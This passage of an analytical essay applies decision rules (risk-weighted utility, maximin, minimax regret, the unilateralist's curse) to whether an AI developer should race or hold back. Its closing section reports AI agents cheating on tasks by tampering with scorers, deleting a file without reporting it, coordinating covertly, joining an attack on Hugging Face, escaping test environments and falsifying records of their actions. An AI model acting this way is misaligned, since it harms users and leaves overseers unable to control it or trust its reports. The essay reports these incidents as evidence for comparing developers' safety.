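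So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together. Their leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to go on to the summit and risk serious injury to them all. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice could harm people, the more cautious among them should count for more. Buchak's principle is stronger and would let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious decide the matter. Even on Pettigrew's weaker principle, a bold donor choosing for humanity might have to use a cautious risk function, because most people dislike risk.

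Pettigrew does not recommend that anyone act on this. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's values or with judging actions only by their results. He writes of the overall conclusion, "I confess, I don't know." He hopes the paper will make people think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions.

### Replies to Pettigrew

If Pettigrew's argument worked, a developer could take some comfort from a reckless race, since extinction would at least rule out a long miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. Whatever their attitude to risk, anyone who can make a miserable future less likely should do so by making good futures more likely, rather than extinction. They also doubt that extinction could come about voluntarily. The realistic means include war and faster progress towards advanced AI,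 which could make a miserable future more likely. For example, advanced AI might disempower humanity without killing it.

This reply also applies to a developer that races for fear of tyranny. Suppose a developer that held back could cut the chance of tyranny in the earlier example from 20% to 10%, perhaps by helping to set up international controls, and that the middling future became 10 percentage points more likely as a result. Holding back would then score 39.1, well above the 26.5 for racing.

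Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except perhaps as their elected representatives or legal proxies. They think a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent would explain more naturally why many people want the hikers' leader to turn back, though they do not claim that this duty exists. It would also explain why a doctor need not find out how cautious a patient is before performing a risky operation the patient has agreed to. AI developers are neither elected nor anyone's legal proxy, so on this view they do not need to survey how much risk people like. But if the duty is real, they still may not impose significant risks on people who have not agreed to them.

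Another difficulty is that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold, so each would have favoured the other option. If the parent must follow the attitude of whichever child exists, both choices are wrong. An AI race and a long slowdown would also produce different people, perhaps with different attitudes to risk, so a developer can't rely on those attitudes for a neutral answer.

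Mogensen accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should respect other people's attitudes to risk, but denies that this supports Pettigrew's conclusion. An example from Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title illustrates why. Two people each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would give one 11 and the other 0. Total welfare would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so someone who adds up welfare first and applies the risk function to the total will toss the coin. But if both people have r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each, so both would refuse it. Respecting their attitudes seems to mean judging the gamble from each person's position before adding up. Pettigrew instead applies a shared risk function to the total.

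According to Mogensen, Pettigrew answers in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that we must justify to people the risk function we use, not the choice that results from it. Mogensen finds this implausible. If respect for people requires us to consult their attitudes to risk, it should also stop us from choosing a gamble that all of them reject. And the longtermists Pettigrew is addressing need not accept an ideal of respect that does not rest on producing good results.

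Judging gambles from each person's position also does not work for people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in the futures where they don't exist. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes to risk may matter little for the very long run. This weakens any claim by a developer to be cautious, or bold, on behalf of future generations.

It doesn't weaken the claims of people now alive. If they would all fare equally well or badly in each outcome and have the same attitude to risk, the developer reaches the same decision whether it adds up their welfare before or after applying the risk function. The order matters if the race would make some people rich and others powerless, and nobody knows in advance who will be which. Those individual risks can cancel out in the total, so a developer that looked only at the total could approve a race that every one of them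 would refuse.

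## Choosing by the worst case

Buchak's rule gives worse outcomes extra weight but still counts better ones. A developer could go further and judge each option only by its worst possible outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for doing this. One is aversion to ambiguity, the idea that people who cannot give sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which is closer to Buchak's reason for caution. A developer that distrusts every published estimate of AI risk may find aversion to ambiguity more natural.

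### Four rules with similar names

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, groups maximin with three other cautious rules, and the four are easy to confuse. The example of the traveller choosing a road to the airport can help distinguish them. The motorway is worth 100 if it is clear and 0 if it jams, and the back road is worth 85 either way. Let u(a, s) be the utility of option a in state s, where a state is something the chooser does not control, such as whether the motorway jams.

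Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. It scores each option by its lowest utility in any state,

min over s of u(a, s),

and the option with the highest score wins. The back road wins by 85 to 0. Probabilities do not appear in the formula, so the answer would be the same if the motorway jammed once in a million years.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the best and worst cases,

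α × (highest utility) + (1 − α) × (lowest utility),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures optimism. If α is 0, this is maximin. The motorway scores 100α and the back road 85, so only a traveller with an α above 0.85 would take the motorway.

Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares the options within each state. An option's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best option there, and its score is the largest regret it could bring:

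max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)],

where b runs over all the options. The lowest score wins. The motorway's largest regret is 85, if it jams, and the back road's is 15, if the motorway turns out to have been clear. Here the rule agrees with maximin, but suppose breakfast matters so much that catching the plane without it rates only 40. Maximin still favours the back road, by 40 to 0. The largest regrets are now 40 for the motorway and 60 for the back road, so a traveller who minimizes regret takes the motorway.

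Maxmin expected utility sounds almost the same as maximin, but it does use probabilities. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published it in 1989, for people who cannot settle on a single set of them. An option's score is its lowest expected utility under any probabilities the chooser finds credible:

min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(a, s),

where C is the set of credible probability distributions and the sum runs over the states. If the traveller thinks the chance of a jam is somewhere between 5% and 25%, the motorway's expected utility is between 95 and 75. Its score is therefore 75, and the back road wins. If the highest credible chance were 12%, the motorway would score 88 and win. When C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. When it contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin.

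Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from axioms, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did with expected utility, but they weaken the independence axiom so that it covers only mixtures with a sure outcome. They also assume that someone indifferent between two bets finds a mixture of them at least as good. For example, suppose an urn holds blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A bet on either colour might be hopeless, but choosing the colour by coin toss gives an even chance of winning, whatever the proportions.

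*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter test, which counts choosing an option as "objectively rational" only if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every credible probability. With a range of 5% to 25%, neither road meets that test. A traveller using the maxmin rule would still take the back road, but could not expect to convince a more hopeful companion who accepted the same range.

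### The three-outcome example again

In the three-outcome example, catastrophe is possible whether the developer races or holds back as part of a joint slowdown. Both options have a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Hurwicz's rule does too, because both also have a best case of 100.

Minimax regret requires knowing how each option would turn out in the same circumstances, which the earlier table does not show. The table below gives one illustrative set of outcomes. If its five rows have probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 25% and 25%, they reproduce the original example, although minimax regret does not use these probabilities.

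| Circumstances | Race | Hold back | Regret from racing | Regret from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can align advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment is possible but needs extra time | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AI is safe but disappointing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment is easy, and the slowdown ends | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment is easy, but the slowdown never ends | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

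The largest regret is 50 either way, so the options tie again, but a small change in the ratings would break the tie. The developer should hold back if a middling future rates above 50 and race if it rates below 50. If flourishing rates 1,000,000, holding back could bring a regret of 999,950 and racing still only 50. A developer that minimized its largest regret would then race even if the last row had a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, so this supposedly cautious rule can be as reckless as expected utility at its most fanatical.

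Adding one row can reverse that answer. The new row could be a case where alignment needs extra time and a slowdown provides it, leading to a flourishing future. Racing could then bring a regret of 1,000,000, slightly more than the 999,950 for holding back, so under this rule the developer should hold back. Someone who uses the rule has to be confident that the list of circumstances is complete.

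### Which outcome counts as worst

Maximin gives a definite answer if only one option can lead to the worst outcome. Suppose holding back removed every chance of extinction or loss of control, leaving a middling future as its worst case. The worst case would then be 0 for racing and 50 for holding back, so maximin would rule out racing, however small its chance of catastrophe and however good its other possible outcomes.

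Suppose instead that a rival's lasting tyranny is worse than extinction and can happen only if the developer holds back, as in the tyranny example. Maximin then requires racing for any probability of tyranny above zero, even if the tyranny's utility is only −1. Buchak's rule favoured racing in that example only if the tyranny's utility was below about −39.

In the passage by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that Rendall and colleagues quote, "Better dead than Red" means that losing to an adversary seemed worse than *risking* nuclear war. This is a weaker claim than that defeat is worse than extinction. Someone who rates victory at 100, defeat at 80 and extinction at 0 thinks defeat is far better than extinction, but would still maximize expected utility by accepting up to a 20% risk of extinction to turn certain defeat into victory. For maximin to favor racing, defeat must actually be worse than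 extinction. If it is, and racing is sure to prevent defeat, a developer should race however high the risk of extinction.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that if several powers reason this way, the result is "global Russian roulette". Each could judge a rival's victory worse than extinction and conclude that it must race.

Rendall and colleagues think it reasonable to worry that superintelligence could sustain totalitarian rule, since it would be so useful for coercion and manipulation. But they point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. A developer that races might also lose. If tyranny is the worst outcome and can follow whether or not the developer races, maximin again gives a tie.

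### Elster on nuclear power

The same difficulty arose earlier with nuclear power. In *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power*, Elster (1979) applied maximin to the choice between nuclear and fossil power. Nuclear power's worst case was worse, so the rule favoured fossil fuels.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that Elster thinks maximin is appropriate when people can identify the worst case and the alternatives have the same best consequences. Power stations come close to this, because electricity is much the same however one generates it. Sunstein remarks that the example now looks badly out of date. Someone who thought extreme global warming was the worst result of burning coal, and worse than any reactor accident, could reverse the recommendation without learning anything new about reactors.

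A developer cannot easily use Elster's reasoning. In the three-outcome example, the options share a best case, but they also share a worst case. If the slowdown is certain to be permanent, its best case is only a middling future, and Elster's condition fails. Rendall and colleagues cite the 1979 paper for the more modest point that it would be foolish to ignore warnings about AI, even if one thinks they are probably unfounded. One can accept that without adopting maximin, since expected utility also gives weight to improbable disasters.

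### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known defender of maximin, the philosopher John Rawls, did not recommend it for every choice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people agreeing on the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He argued that they should choose by maximin because their situation had three features, which Sunstein sets out:

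- They cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
- They care very little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all of these conditions held to a high degree, and otherwise regarded it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

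The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006. In his example, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the probabilities would give up the chance of an extra $50. Under Gardiner's Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, we should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Gardiner argued that climate change qualified because its probabilities were unreliable, its effects might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

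*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that this principle captures people's intuitions about precaution and argues that a few practices from navigation capture them better. But even if Gardiner is right about climate change, the race to build advanced AI fits Rawls's conditions less well.

The condition about probabilities nearly holds. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. But he also thinks complete ignorance of probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually put some limits on them. A developer's argument for racing depends on its being safer than its rivals, which is a claim about probabilities. If it knows too little to make any such claim, it has no reason to think its own victory would be safer than theirs.

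The condition that the other options have unacceptable outcomes holds whether a developer is considering racing or holding back, because either its own AI or a rival's could cause a catastrophe.

Rawls's remaining condition, that the chooser cares little for gains above a guaranteed minimum, is the hardest to meet. It assumes people could live with that minimum. A developer that holds back alone does not guarantee such a minimum, and neither does the slowdown in the three-outcome example, which still has a 5% chance of catastrophe. The possible gains are also large. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth, and someone with a fatal illness would probably care a lot about a possible cure.

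However, some of the gains from racing matter less than they seem to. Elster noted that when everyone wants to be ahead of everyone else, all must work as hard as they can just to keep their positions, and all could be better off if they agreed to stop. A developer's wish to be first is partly of this kind. A joint slowdown of a year or two would only delay most of the other gains, although some people would die waiting for them. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a short, effective joint pause much more strongly than a permanent ban or one developer stopping alone.

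### Harsanyi's objection and the replies

From the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, most theorists favoured maximin or a related rule for choices under uncertainty. According to *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975), they changed their minds as they realized that such rules often recommended unacceptable choices. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of flying is death in a crash. Maximin therefore favours staying, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. It would also rule out driving over a bridge or getting married, because either could end in disaster.

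Harsanyi objects that maximin violates continuity, the axiom that rules out refusing every risk of catastrophe, however small. Maximin lets a very unlikely event determine the decision. He grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that this happens only when maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same choices.

Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was meant for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense" because one can enlarge the examples at will. For instance, instead of asking which of two patients should get a scarce drug, one can ask how a whole country should divide its medical budget. Rawls's reply would not settle much about AI even if it succeeded. A race that could end in human extinction is a large-scale matter, but that does not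 make it sensible to let a one-in-a-billion possibility decide whether to race.

A better reply is that the Chicago job does not meet Rawls's conditions. The applicant can estimate the risk of a crash from airline accident records, and cares a great deal about getting the better job. Sunstein makes a related point against economists who say that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. If nobody can assign a probability to the disaster, nobody can say that the chooser is giving up a great deal to avoid a tiny chance of it. But if people know that the probability lies between, say, 0.02% and 0.05%, the objection applies again.

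Rawls can also be defended on different grounds. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not a technical point of decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to model people's autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi modeled impersonal concern by giving everyone an equal chance of occupying each position in society. This may justify Rawls's approach in a theory of justice, but it gives a developer no reason to ignore probabilities when choosing how fast to build AI.

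Harsanyi's objection applies to only some of the risks in an AI race. A 20% chance of catastrophe is far greater than the risk of boarding a plane, and a developer can take it seriously without using maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but says it can be attractive when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, partly because cost-benefit analysis may then favour eliminating them anyway. The objection is much stronger against a developer that races because of a remote chance of tyranny, and it is also strong against a critic who would give up every benefit of AI to remove the last billionth of the risk.

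Maximin can also be expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, and up to 90% likely. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything it has on a few of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left for the other hazards, including the very likely ones.

### Making a worst-case rule usable

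A developer using a worst-case rule needs a limit on which possibilities count. Every option could conceivably lead to disaster, so without a limit the rule forbids every step, "including no step at all", as Sunstein says of precaution in general (*The Paralyzing Principle*). Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is the right kind of limit, but it leaves open how likely a threat has to be.

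Applying a minimum probability to each option separately works badly. In the three-outcome example, if the developer ignores outcomes with a probability below 10%, catastrophe counts against racing but not against the slowdown, so maximin favours the slowdown. The two options tie if the minimum is 3%, because catastrophe then counts against both, or if it is 25%, because catastrophe then counts against neither. In the two-outcome example, a minimum of 19% would ignore the 18% risk from racing but count the 20% risk from holding back alone. A developer could also exclude catastrophe under any minimum by dividing it into enough kinds that each falls below the minimum.

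A better approach is to decide first which outcomes are credible, then count each one against every option that could lead to it. Credible outcomes would include extinction, loss of control, and lasting tyranny under either a rival or the winner's own government. But both racing and holding back could lead to any of these, so the developer also needs a way to break ties.

Rawls had a tie-breaking rule for comparing societies. As Harsanyi explains, if the worst-off people in two societies fare equally well, one compares the second worst-off, and so on. A developer can do the same with the five circumstances in the regret table. From worst to best, racing gives 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and holding back gives 0, 50, 50, 50 and 100, so holding back wins on the second comparison. If someone adds a sixth case, in which a pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented wipes out humanity during the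 slowdown, racing gets another 100 and holding back another 0. The first three comparisons are now ties, and racing wins the fourth by 100 to 50. As with minimax regret, the result depends on which cases someone chooses to list.

Another way to break the tie is to choose the option with the lowest probability of the worst outcome. This rule favours the slowdown in the three-outcome example (5% against 20%) and racing in the two-outcome example (18% against 20%). It doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the circumstances, but it uses the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. It also faces a new form of Harsanyi's objection, since a difference of a millionth of a percentage point in the chance of catastrophe would outweigh any difference in what happens otherwise.

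A compromise is to set a floor. Sunstein cites research by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, chose to maximize the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. They preferred this to both Rawls's principle and maximizing the average with no minimum. A developer could similarly reject any option whose chance of catastrophe is above some limit, and choose by expected utility among the rest. If it is unsure of the probabilities, it can apply the limit to the highest chance of catastrophe it finds credible, which is cautious in the same way as maxmin expected utility.

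With an illustrative limit of 10% on the chance of catastrophe, the developer in the three-outcome example would hold back within the joint slowdown. All five options in the earlier table exceed that limit. If the developer must choose one anyway, the least dangerous is to seek a joint slowdown and race only if that fails, which carries a 14.8% chance of catastrophe.

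## Allowing for error about one's own safety

In the two-outcome example, a developer believed that its own victory carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carried 20%, so racing lowered the overall risk from 20% to 18%. Suppose the developer was wrong about itself and its true risk was 18%. Racing would then give

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 22% = 8% + 13.2% = 21.2%.

The developer's true safety margin would be 2 points, below the break-even margin of 5, so it would be making a catastrophe more likely while believing the opposite. The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.

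An error of 8 points would not be surprising. Unlike an airline with a record of crashes, an AI developer has no past catastrophes from which to estimate its risk. It has to rely on indirect signs, such as how its models behave in tests.

### Correcting a measured margin

Suppose the developer's staff assess both companies and measure a safety margin of 10 points. They know the assessment's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about a third of such assessments would miss the true margin by more than 10 points. Before looking at the result, they considered how much AI developers are likely to differ and made a prior estimate of 0, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

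If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the measurement. The measurement's weight is

prior variance / (prior variance + error variance) = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2,

and the corrected margin is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. The measurement gets little weight because its typical error is twice as large as the typical difference between developers. With a margin of 2 points, racing gives the same 21.2% as before, so the developer should hold back. There is still about a 25% chance that its true margin is above 5.

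To justify racing, the measured margin would have to be above 25 points, which is more than the rival's entire risk of 20%. Alternatively, a measured margin of 10 points would be enough if the assessment were more accurate, with a standard deviation below 5 points.

A developer founded to make AI safe may object to a prior of 0. With a prior above 3.75 points, the same measurement would justify racing. But if one compares each developer with the average of the others, the margins add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. A developer that chooses a higher prior needs evidence that doesn't apply equally to its rivals. Good founding intentions are weak evidence, because more than one AI company was founded in the belief that others would develop AI less safely.

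The developer also has to estimate its rival's risk, which it knows less about. Suppose the 10-point error comes from independent errors of 6 points about itself and 8 about the rival (6² + 8² = 10²). If the developer learned its own risk exactly, the corrected margin would rise only to 2.8 points. If it learned the rival's exactly instead, the corrected margin would be 4.1 points. Neither margin would be enough to justify racing on this evidence.

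This method corrects only for random error, so the developer must subtract any bias first. If companies typically overrate their own margins by 5 points, a measured margin of 10 becomes 5, which the method then corrects to 1.

Psychologists and economists have found such biases in other settings. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of a group of American students ranked themselves in the safer half of drivers in their group. In 1999, the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published experiments in which people chose whether to enter a market. Too many entered when profits depended on skill, and the excess was larger when participants had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers seem to have forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason. People who start an AI company because they think they can build AI more safely than others may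 make the same mistake.

The bias does not always run in that direction, though. Don Moore and Paul Healy reported in 2008 that people tend to place themselves above others on easy tasks and below others on hard ones, and aligning advanced AI is hard. None of this research studied AI developers, so it gives a reason to suspect a bias but does not show how large it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* accepts the general point, giving protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason to use outside assessors.

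### The unilateralist's curse

Even unbiased developers can race too often as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All care only about the common good, and each acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive. Their average estimate may be accurate, but the action happens if even one of them is too optimistic.

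Let V be the true value of the action, and suppose it is negative. If F is the cumulative distribution of each person's error, the chance that a given person wrongly judges the action to be good is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that five developers are equally safe, so that each has a true margin of 0. Each measures its own margin with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, and races if the result is above the break-even margin of 5. Racing would be harmful, since the true margin is 5 points below break-even, or half a standard deviation. Yet each developer has a 31% chance of concluding that it should race, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. The highest of the five measurements would average almost 12 points. A developer that measures a margin of 10 should therefore consider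 whether it is the safest or only had the most favorable error.

If the developers rely on the same tests and share the same assumptions, their errors will be similar. The chance that at least one of them is wrong then falls towards 31%, but when one is wrong, the others probably are too.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same comparison and treats the other bidders' lower estimates as evidence about the price. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, a developer can ask what its margin would be if every other developer had considered racing and decided against it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation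 of 1, the only person able to act should go ahead if their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, about 1.

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents can largely avoid the curse by allowing for their own fallibility, and that people are wrong to think it afflicts any group of agents. The numbers here support this. If all five developers corrected their measurements as above and raced only when the measured margin was above 25 points, the chance that at least one of them raced would fall from 84% to about 3%. But a developer has to know roughly how large its errors are to do this, and overconfident developers are the least likely to know.

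The original model does not fit an AI race perfectly. It assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a developer that claims to be safer than its rivals denies this. It also assumes that one person's action is enough to determine the outcome, whereas each new entrant to a race can speed it up further. The curse applies most directly to the decision to start a race, and to judgements that all developers must make about the same facts, such as how much harm acceleration does. A developer that joins a race already under way did not start it, but may still have joined because it overestimated how much safer it is than its rivals.

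One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is close to the argument for racing. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

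#### Sharing the decision

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and, if they still disagree, let the group decide. A majority vote works well in their model because it follows the middle estimate, not the highest. They give the example of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

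A vote among AI developers would require deciding who counts as a developer. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people may be unable to act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never developed the means. Leaving them out biases the vote in favour of acting. A vote among today's leading AI companies would have this bias, because it would exclude anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to build. It would also exclude almost everyone a catastrophe would affect.

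The curse can also work against caution. If a joint slowdown needs every developer's consent, the developer who thinks least of it can block it. Suppose the slowdown's true value is positive and equal to half the standard deviation of each developer's error in estimating it. The chance that at least one of five developers judges it to be bad is again 84%.

The most common objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent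 action so strongly that a bias towards it may have done some good. The second reply does little to justify AI developers acting alone, because investors and customers reward a company for moving first.

### What the decision rules do with uncertainty about safety

Suppose the developer thinks its own risk is equally likely to be 8% or 28%. The average is 18%, and the chance of catastrophe if it races is 21.2%, the same as if it were sure its risk was 18%. Expected utility and bounded utility both depend only on this overall chance.

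Risk-weighted utility gives the same answer if the developer first combines its uncertainties into a single probability for each outcome. With r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 and 100, racing scores 0.788² × 100 = 62.1, and holding back alone scores 64. The developer could instead apply the risk function twice, once to the gamble under each possible figure and once to its uncertainty about which figure is right. The spread between the figures would then lower racing's score to 59.1. But when the uncertainties are combined, a shaky estimate of 18% gives the same result as a solid one under all of these rules.

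The developer's uncertainty still matters to these rules in other ways, because it determines how far to correct a measurement, as above, and makes information valuable. After the correction, the developer's margin has an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the developer could learn the true margin before choosing, it would race only when the margin was above 5, which is about a quarter of the time, and would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.27 points on average. Waiting for better evidence is therefore worthwhile if the wait adds less risk than that.

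The rules for ambiguity account for uncertainty directly. Suppose the developer can say only that its own risk is between 5% and 28% and its rival's is between 15% and 30%, and that any combination is credible. The table keeps the 40% chance of winning and the 2 percentage points of added risk, and it uses the midpoint of each range to calculate expected utility.

| Rule | What it compares | Race | Hold back alone | Choice |
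|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, bounded or risk-weighted utility | Chance of catastrophe at the midpoints | 22.1% | 22.5% | Race |
| Maxmin expected utility | Highest credible chance of catastrophe | 31.2% | 30% | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Largest avoidable rise in the chance of catastrophe | 7.2 points | 8 points | Race |
| Maximin | Worst outcome | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Tie |

Maxmin expected utility assumes that both companies are as dangerous as they could credibly be. On that assumption, the developer's risk is 28% and the other company's is 30%. The 2-point difference is too small to offset the risk added by haste. The rule would favour racing if the developer could show that its own risk was no more than 25%.

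Minimax regret compares the worst mistake the developer could make by racing with the worst it could make by holding back. If it races when its own risk is 28% and the rival's is 15%, it raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 22.2%. If it holds back when its own risk is 5% and the rival's is 30%, the chance is 30% instead of the 22% it would have been with racing. The second mistake is slightly worse, adding 8 percentage points rather than 7.2, so the rule favours racing. If the developer's own risk could be above 30%, the rule would favour holding back.

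Both results depend on the ranges, which the developer chooses. If the developer is sure its own risk is no higher than 20%, even a very cautious rule will let it race. The ranges also let the two risks vary independently, though they probably rise and fall together. If alignment turns out to be very hard, both companies will be dangerous, so a case where one has a 28% risk and the other 15% may not be credible.

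When the developer is no safer than its rivals and knows it, racing adds 2 points of risk without any benefit, so every rule that uses probabilities favours holding back. Maximin still ranks the two options equally.

### Evidence that developers differ

Some AI models behave much better than others in tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

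| Developer | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. But Google's models range from 8% to 62.8%, a far wider gap than that between the three largest developers' best models. The tracker is therefore better evidence about particular models than about the companies that make them, and a company's position could change with its next release.

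It is an open question whether petty cheating by a model is a sign of worse misbehavior. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asserts that it is, and there is some evidence for this view. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

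However, OpenAI, the company with the lowest cheating rate in December, had also had the most serious known incident in July. It was testing several models on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

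The models in the incident were older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem since. It may also be that testing single agents in 25 scenarios would never reveal what hundreds of agents do together. A developer comparing itself with OpenAI would draw very different conclusions depending on which of these it believed.

Anthropic has had incidents too. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies. Amodei calls the incidents elsewhere in the industry, including those at Anthropic, similar but less severe. He may well be right, but he is the chief executive of a competitor. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK government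 evaluation also found that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Such counts are a poor way to compare developers, because a company whose models do more work will have more incidents, and a company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will seem more dangerous than one that reports little.

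Safety indexes cover a company's practices as well as its models. In the July 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control very advanced AI. Some of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI describes which outside organizations tested its o3 model. Transparency scores measure what companies disclose, some of which has little to do with catastrophe. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earns a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler and how websites can opt out.

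The evidence supports a prior in which developers differ (a standard deviation above zero), and probably one in which some companies are clearly worse than others. It gives much weaker support for a 10-point difference in the chance of catastrophe, especially between the two or three companies with the best results.

### What the measures leave out

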